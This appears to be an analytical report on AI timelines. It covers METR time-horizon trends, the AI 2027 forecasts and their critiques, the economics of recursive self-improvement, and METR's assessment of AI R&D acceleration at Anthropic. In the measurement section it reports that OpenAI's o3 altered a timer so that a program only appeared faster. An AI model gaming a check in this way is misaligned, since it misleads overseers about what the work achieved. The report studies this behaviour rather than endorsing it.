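To get from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours, the time horizon has to grow a little more than tenfold, which takes 3.4 doublings. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, it has to grow 125-fold, which takes 7 doublings. The dates below are counted from the middle of March 2026.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
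| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| About 4 months (later estimates) | Around May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | January 2028 | December 2029 |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, AI reaches a time horizon of one working year before 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could accept any row of this table, so the larger disagreements are about whether the trend will last and how long a horizon AI needs before it can do research without people.

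No experiment has settled the second of these. *Second Thoughts* points out that most people's jobs don't require much planning more than a month ahead, which suggests that a one-month horizon might be enough to automate a lot of work. But Marcus says in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer's job may involve overseeing projects that last for months or years. A manager can divide a long project into short tasks for an AI, but somebody still has to work out the right division and notice when the plan is failing. If AI needs a horizon of ten working years to do that, it needs another 3.3 doublings. The date then becomes September 2028 at the fastest rate, August 2029 at four months per doubling, and September 2031 at the slowest.

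The starting point is uncertain too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Mythos's scores on other tests to estimate that its 50% horizon was around 40 hours. If he is right and the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working year about five months sooner than it would from a 16-hour starting point.

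### The AI Futures Project's model

The forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 was a more elaborate version of this calculation. It combined the time horizon at the start, how quickly that horizon was doubling, the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, and how much AI would speed up its own development along the way. It used a range of values for each quantity, and a computer drew from those ranges many times to produce a spread of dates.

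They also thought the doublings might get shorter. In one version of the forecast, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. Their main argument was that AI as capable as people could complete tasks of any length that people can, and an ordinary exponential curve never reaches that point, so growth must at some stage become faster than exponential. Todd argues similarly that an AI which has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied under his post that junior programmers don't develop like this, because being able to add a major feature in a few weeks doesn't make someone ready to lead a million-line project for years.

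The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling after March 2026 takes four months, the horizon reaches a working year in about 21 months, in December 2027, compared with 28 months if the doubling time stays constant. Raising the requirement from one working year to ten then delays the date by only about six months, instead of thirteen. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months in total (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on), so the horizon would become infinite in July 2029, whatever length of task a superhuman coder needs to complete.

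In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of his main criticisms was that this curve's shape had little support in theory or data and largely determined the result. The curve reaches an infinite horizon after ten times the length of the first doubling, however short the horizon is at the start. A forecaster could therefore start with an AI that can do only a few seconds of work and still predict a superhuman coder within a few years.

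His other objections were about evidence. METR's record then covered only about a dozen AI models, and curves with very different shapes can fit a dozen points closely and then diverge widely. He also ran the model backwards from 2025. It did not reproduce METR's measurements for earlier years, partly because it assumed that AI was already speeding up research by an increasing amount. That mismatch needs a good explanation, although a model that fits the past can still be wrong about the future.

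Lifland replied for the group and accepted several of titotal's corrections. He still thought that doubling times could plausibly keep getting shorter, and that writing down uncertain assumptions was better than leaving them unstated. The second point is a reasonable defence of building a model, but it gives readers little reason to trust the particular dates, since most of the inputs were the authors' own judgements.

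Results over the next year did not fully fit either side's view. In August 2025 a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the AI 2027 curve had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached only 27 minutes. Mythos then reached about four hours in early 2026, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so the milestone came only a few months late. But progress was far from the smooth curve in the forecast, and one strong model does not establish that doubling times are getting shorter.

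The AI Futures Model, which replaced the old forecast in December 2025, starts with a company's research inputs, including computing power, human researchers and AI labour. It uses these to calculate "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It then converts effective compute into a time horizon, using METR's past results. Each forecaster still has to choose the horizon that counts as an automated coder, and the model still allows successive doublings of the horizon to get easier.

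Writing code is only part of research, so the model includes further steps between automated coding and superintelligence. One is learning to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls "research taste". In the model, an automated coder lets a company run experiments more efficiently, within the limits of its computing power. As AI gains better taste, the company also learns more from each experiment. AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher once it is better than the best people at both coding and choosing experiments. The model then projects AI that outperforms experts in every field, followed by superintelligence. How quickly that happens depends on how strongly better AI and faster research reinforce each other.

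METR's data is relevant mainly to the first part of the model, up to the automated coder. There is no comparable record of AI's research taste, and none at all of what happens once it exceeds the best human's. Todd reported in spring 2026 that, with Kokotajlo's median settings, the model put takeoff about two years after AI had begun to speed up progress by a factor of 1.2. Most of that figure comes from assumptions about research that nobody has yet seen an AI do, rather than from METR's graph. METR (2026) mentions in its February progress report that one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the model. That version covers only the period until AI research is almost fully automated.

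### How good are the measurements?

METR's January set contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. The headline figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the longest tasks are few and that METR has often had to guess how long a person would take on them. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote of these results that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year at four months per doubling.

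Cotra still changed her mind because of them. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, she thought that was much too conservative. Noise makes the exact horizon of Opus 4.6 uncertain, but the model also solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and random error in the human timings can't explain that.

Witkin objects that METR measured how long its tasks take people using a very small and biased sample, drawn from its own circles. Naam adds that the times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the task's field could be up to ten times faster. If the times were all wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too, so the doubling time wouldn't change, but the error would change what a horizon of one working year means.

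Cheating affects the scores more directly. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and in some attempts o3 altered the timer so that the program only appeared faster. Counting such an attempt as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The choice matters most for the newest models, because they fail so few tasks that reclassifying a handful can change the estimated horizon a lot.

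### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus mainly objects that METR's best-known graph uses a success threshold of only 50 per cent. He accepts that Mythos solved nearly all of METR's tasks by that standard, but says it has plenty of room to improve at 80 per cent and still more at 95. If a project has ten steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects the failures, the whole project succeeds about 11 per cent of the time.

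An AI's low reliability matters less when its work is easy to check. If a program can test each attempt automatically, a company can run the AI five times and keep a version that works. It can't do this when judging the result takes an expert a week, or when a mistake stays hidden until much later.

Requiring a higher success rate delays the date without necessarily changing the trend. Witkin himself says that the rate of improvement is similar at 80 per cent. In March 2026 the horizon was four hours at 80 per cent and 16 hours at 50 per cent, so reaching a working year would take nine doublings instead of seven. At four months per doubling, the date moves from July 2028 to March 2029. The delay would be much longer if the two horizons stopped rising together, as happened for a while in 2025, when Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent but did only about as well as older models at 80.

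### Extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these difficulties. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a single score for each model, so the result depends less on any one set of tasks and doesn't require timing human programmers. Epoch estimates that frontier models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on OpenAI's own version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

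No particular ECI score means that AI can do research without people, so forecasters convert the score into another measure. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate, its seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would end between May and September 2028.

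The two methods agree well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already tested and both measures use mostly well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check. If performance on such tasks is a poor guide to AI's ability to do real research, both forecasts will be wrong.

The choice of index can also affect whether a model appears to be ahead of trend. Todd reported that Mythos was roughly on trend on an estimate of its ECI score, but represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version. He gave more weight to Anthropic's index because he thought it included more of the programming and agent tasks that matter for speeding up AI research. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, with one converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models.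 Anthropic had previously been behind, so a jump for Anthropic could be ordinary progress for the field.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection to drawing these lines, which is that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every step is the same size, the way every degree Celsius is. Going from 150 to 160 on an index may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 140 to 150. Time horizons have a real unit, but doubling from one hour to two may still be easier than doubling from one year to two. A straight line on either graph describes results on the test, and a forecaster needs a separate argument that the ability to do research will follow it.

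### Clean tasks and messy work

Most work in a research laboratory is not scored automatically. The instructions are often unclear, colleagues want different things, and a bad decision may not show for months. METR rated its original tasks for this kind of messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. According to *Second Thoughts*, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found a similar trend in its messier and cleaner tasks, but none of them was as messy as writing a research paper.

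METR tried to fill some of this gap in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Because timing people on very long tasks is impractical, the new method relies more on estimates of difficulty. This extends the scale beyond the limit of the old tasks, but an estimated human time is weaker evidence than a measured one. In the update's full title, METR also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

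Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI tests that METR could use. METR's staff scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, but designing a good test is close to what an AI researcher does, and METR's staff are unusually well qualified to judge the results.

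Companies have also begun to publish their agents' success rates on in-house work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more than half the time on these tasks, which are much shorter than 16 hours. OpenAI warns that the figures depend partly on which tasks staff delegated. If people give harder work to better models, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models improve.

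Naam uses figures like these to argue that the famous graphs are badly misleading. He calculates that AI can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability, after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. Extrapolating from the ECI gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the original AI 2027 scenario is off by more than a factor of 100. A constant gap of 33 times would equal only five doublings, or less than two years of growth. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

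His conclusion depends heavily on the 80% standard. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published success rates, with each group of tasks placed at its middle length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. The 50% horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

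If each of these trends continued, OpenAI's agents would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year by late 2030 at 50 per cent reliability, and by about 2046 at 80 per cent. Neither date deserves much confidence, because the curves are based on four numbers and the 80 per cent points are well outside the range of tasks those numbers cover. The hours also may not be comparable with METR's. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know the code, 200 of its hours could equal 2,000 of METR's, and the earlier date would move to the middle of 2029.

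## Could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Forecasts that put superintelligence a year or so after automated AI research depend on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. The economists and AI researchers who model this loop mostly agree that it exists, but disagree about whether it would keep accelerating progress or only give a boost that fades as good ideas become harder to find.

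### How the loop works

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as a good human. The copies find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, so the company can now run 2,000 on the same chips, and it sets them all to work on the next improvement. (Other discoveries would make each copy a better researcher instead of adding copies.) Progress speeds up if the 2,000 copies halve the computing power again in less time than the first 1,000 needed, but slows down if the second halving is so much harder that even 2,000 copies take longer.

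The real numbers could be much larger. Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of AI researchers from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, which suggests that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models, leaving none for customers, and that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models.

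The feedback loop runs fastest through software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. AI can also help design better chips, but a new design only matters after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. Speeding up chip production itself would be slower still, because it would probably take robots and new factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue buys more chips.

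Most of the research therefore holds the number of chips fixed and examines whether software alone could produce an explosion. If software alone fell a little short, the hardware loops might make up the difference. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought, and three co-authors. In that model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate.

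### When does progress speed up?

Researchers use a number called *r* to describe the balance between having more researchers and facing harder problems. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software efficiency has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much.

The level of software, *S*, is proportional to *Q*^*r*, where *Q* is the total research done so far. To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *Q* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

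Progress accelerates at *r* = 1.2, because each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and slows at *r* = 0.7, because each takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the current pace of software progress.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings take |
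|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About 2 years 4 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | About 1 year 3 months |

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They use an average *r* of about 1.4, but also assume that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the speed, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number exactly doubles the speed, as in the table, the same *r* gives a tenfold speed-up in nearly two years. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and a company that suddenly gained millions of researchers would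 probably start faster.

### What is the value of *r*?

Nobody has measured *r* for AI systems doing AI research by themselves, so the estimates come from the history of human research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the effort going into it grew. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the main estimates alongside its own. Two come from 2025 Forethought reports, one by Daniel Eth and Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several fields of AI.

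| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Software progress compared with growth in research inputs | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
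| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The data behind these estimates are also poor. Ho and Whitfill, for example, measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they drew the field too narrowly, they missed people whose work contributed to it.

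Chan and colleagues think that estimates of *r* are commonly biased upward because companies used more and more computing power over the years studied, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. If computing power had stayed fixed, as it does in the software loop, the same research might have achieved less. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which have been large in recent years, and this omission makes *r* look too low.

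Most estimates also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the cost of running one. Tadepalli's estimate is the exception. It measures running costs and falls almost exactly at the threshold, but he finds that existing estimates of progress in reducing those costs differ by a factor of ten.

### More researchers or better ones

The standard model's formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough mediocre ones can do anything a brilliant one can. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

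He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, and greater capability lets them do a larger share of the research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company has a huge number of AI researchers waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, since the slower one limits how fast research can progress.

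To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and task lengths. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that it could not yet do. On his central figures, capability is improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency has a margin of only 7 per cent. The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real research.

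When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which describes past AI development. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. His finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws is more reliable, because it depends only on which is lower.

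### Five years of progress in one

Even if *r* is above 1, the explosion could be small, but Davidson has suggested that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If he means ten doublings of software, that is faster than any row in the first table. Growth that fast would be possible at *r* = 1.2 if AI researchers began at about 2.4 times today's pace. Davidson has reason to expect a fast start because he thinks the biggest innovations now come from fewer than a hundred top researchers. Transformer also cites a study based on interviews with AI researchers, which put the speed-up at two to twenty times.

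Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more cautious. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his median forecast is four or five years of AI progress in a single year once AI matches the top human experts at AI research. Five years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. He estimates that Mythos took more than a thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. In a software explosion, AI would have to make a similar advance without the extra chips.

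AI progress normally comes from both more computing power and better methods. Greenblatt therefore estimates, very roughly, that making five years of overall progress in one year would take eight years' worth of better methods. He supports this with a thought experiment in which a company trains a model today with only the computing power that GPT-3 used. He thinks it would about match the best model of three years ago. By his dates, this means that six and a half years of better methods have produced about as much progress as three and a half years of better methods and more computing power combined. At that rate, five years of overall progress would take more than nine years' worth of better methods, so his estimate of eight may be slightly low.

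He expects AI to be good at this work because much of it is easy to check. An AI can make a change, train a small model to see whether it helped, and try again thousands of times. Improvements to AI also tend to add up, whereas a mathematician may get no sign of progress until a proof is complete.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suspected that much recent progress had come from paying human experts for examples and exercises, which AI researchers could not easily replace. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on such data, and that the exercises have improved mainly because people now know which ones to make. Patel pointed out that oil is about 1.5 per cent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even if it is a small share of spending. A strong model trained with very little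 help from experts would be better evidence for Greenblatt's view, but he says only that he expects this to work.

They also disagreed about whether the result would be superintelligent outside computing. Patel doubts an AI could run a chip factory or negotiate with Iran without experience of that work. Greenblatt thinks companies will train AI to learn quickly on the job. He says an AI can already learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, though it doesn't yet match someone who has worked on the code for two years.

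### Can extra researchers replace computing power?

The main objection to a software explosion is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If every idea needs one full experiment, a laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a month can test only 100 ideas a month, whether it has 100 researchers or 100,000. Economists would call researchers and chips complements in this case. But extra researchers might spot bad ideas before testing them, or learn what they need from much smaller experiments. They would then be making up for the lack of chips, and the two would be substitutes.

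Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and there is a limit to how far adding one can help. Above 1, they are substitutes. If the laboratory's researchers and chips count equally at the start, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would have these effects:

| *σ* | Increase in useful research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
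| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies shifted their spending from pay towards computing power. When a fall in the price of something leads companies to spend a larger share of their money on it, they are using it in place of the alternative. This calculation gave a *σ* of 2.58.

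Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. An experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models to show what works for them, and those models had grown enormously, so the price of each such experiment had risen faster than wages. Companies were still spending a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The new estimate of *σ* was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

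A software explosion is plausible if the first estimate is right. Under the second, one could happen only if a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They also had no yearly figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimate if the true ratio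 stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers must matter, since progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many. That is likely true, but the same would happen if researchers and computing power were complements. The laboratory with 100 researchers would test fewer ideas if it lost 90 of them but would gain nothing by hiring 900 more.

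Greenblatt thinks companies waste a lot of computing power on experiments with bugs or badly chosen settings. He also thinks researchers with excellent intuition, who could run each experiment correctly as soon as they thought of it, would get much more out of the same chips. Companies can also develop smaller models, which allows more rounds of experiments, and he believes they have already done so. But he thinks the most likely bottleneck is decisions about very large experiments, which a company can try only a few times.

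Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a one-off improvement in prediction raises the limit without removing it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

### How quickly can each round happen?

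At *r* = 1.9, the tenth doubling in the first table takes about a week, but large training runs can take three months or more. If each improvement required training a new large model, the later doublings could not happen that quickly, however many AI researchers there were.

Many models of an intelligence explosion have a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Nobody expects capability to become literally infinite, but the models imply extremely fast growth shortly before that date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that such a curve requires the time for each round of AI improving AI, which he calls the generation time, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, but the curve has no vertical asymptote.

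Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model several times instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would also help. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these methods can help.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI was already contributing enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating with no further growth in human staff or computing power. This can begin before AI does all the research, so they needed to know how much each improvement in AI currently adds to research.

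They estimate that training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. From Epoch's data they calculate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the loop to sustain itself, that gain has to roughly double the research effort, which means about 15 per cent more research for each ECI point.

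To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scored 16 points lower. AI gave engineers little measurable help then, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

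The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and employees' work is only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 per cent, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They published two months before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

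A doubled rate of progress doesn't by itself show that the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number could pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress could speed up for other reasons while the number is still below 1.

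At the end of September, Chan and colleagues also concluded that AI's help with research had not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark's agreement matters because people inside the companies can see more than outsiders can. But the paper is less useful as a second opinion, since it cites Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion. Much of the other evidence also comes from the same few people. Eth and Davidson are among the 22 authors, and Whitfill and Wu worked on the Cunningham paper.

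Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might become much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answers, without improving as quickly at messier work. It might also speed up some parts of AI development but not others. If AI makes one of two equally expensive parts of training almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. They call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

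### How high is the ceiling?

At some point *r* must fall below 1, because an algorithm can get only so much out of a given chip. Ord thinks an explosion could easily be the start of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears an upper limit. If that limit is high enough, AI could still go far beyond human ability before the curve flattens.

Some parts of AI development have little room to improve. If the programs that carry out a model's basic calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, for example, research can make them at most twice as fast. But other methods have improved by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So for models of that size, there was room in 2019 for at least a 700-fold improvement. How much room is left is unknown.

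If AI researchers can still improve software by a factor of *G* before *r* falls, progress will be *G*^(1 − 1/*r*) times as fast at the end of the explosion as at the start.

| Room for improvement | Final speed-up at *r* = 1.2 | Final speed-up at *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 1,000 times | 3 times | 26 times |
| 1 million times | 10 times | About 700 times |

Greenblatt's median forecast of four or five years of AI progress in one year requires a fairly high limit on how efficient methods can become. His forecast includes eight years' worth of better methods, which would multiply efficiency by about 6,600 if it normally triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, in which case the same eight years would multiply it by 100 million.

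The number of chips may set a lower ceiling. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the largest models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while those for small models became only 1.5 times as efficient. One explanation is that many of the best ideas work only with a lot of computing power. In that case, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms that their company didn't have enough chips to use. But companies may also have found ideas that suit large models because those were the models they were building. If so, millions of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might find ideas that suit smaller models.

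## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. The assessment led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, although Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

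### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. The staff also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI helped. According to thezvi, METR got most of the data it asked for, though Anthropic withheld a few things as too sensitive.

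Outsiders rarely see so much, but Anthropic set the terms. It could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

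METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. The assessment was therefore less independent than an audit Anthropic could not refuse, though none of this shows that METR softened or exaggerated its findings.

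### Two years of progress in one

METR's central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by the reporters Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

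Some of that progress shows only in models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October. These models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

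METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause progress to speed up. Anthropic was still using more compute each year, but the growth rate had not increased, so compute growth could explain steady progress but not the speedup.

Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

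METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power for training or experiments, or room to improve algorithms. It found no convincing evidence of a significant one. This matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main objection to an explosion driven by software alone. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, and it warns that it may have missed some. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't check how large METR's remaining doubts are.

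### How firm is the figure?

METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval, which measures only how much the result could vary by chance under one method. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

One such choice is the date when the faster trend is assumed to begin. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical report on the model, gave two estimates of the acceleration. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, which came two months before Mythos. The second estimate depended almost entirely on the jump to one new model.

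The result is also lower, at 1.4 times the earlier rate, when METR includes models from every developer. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

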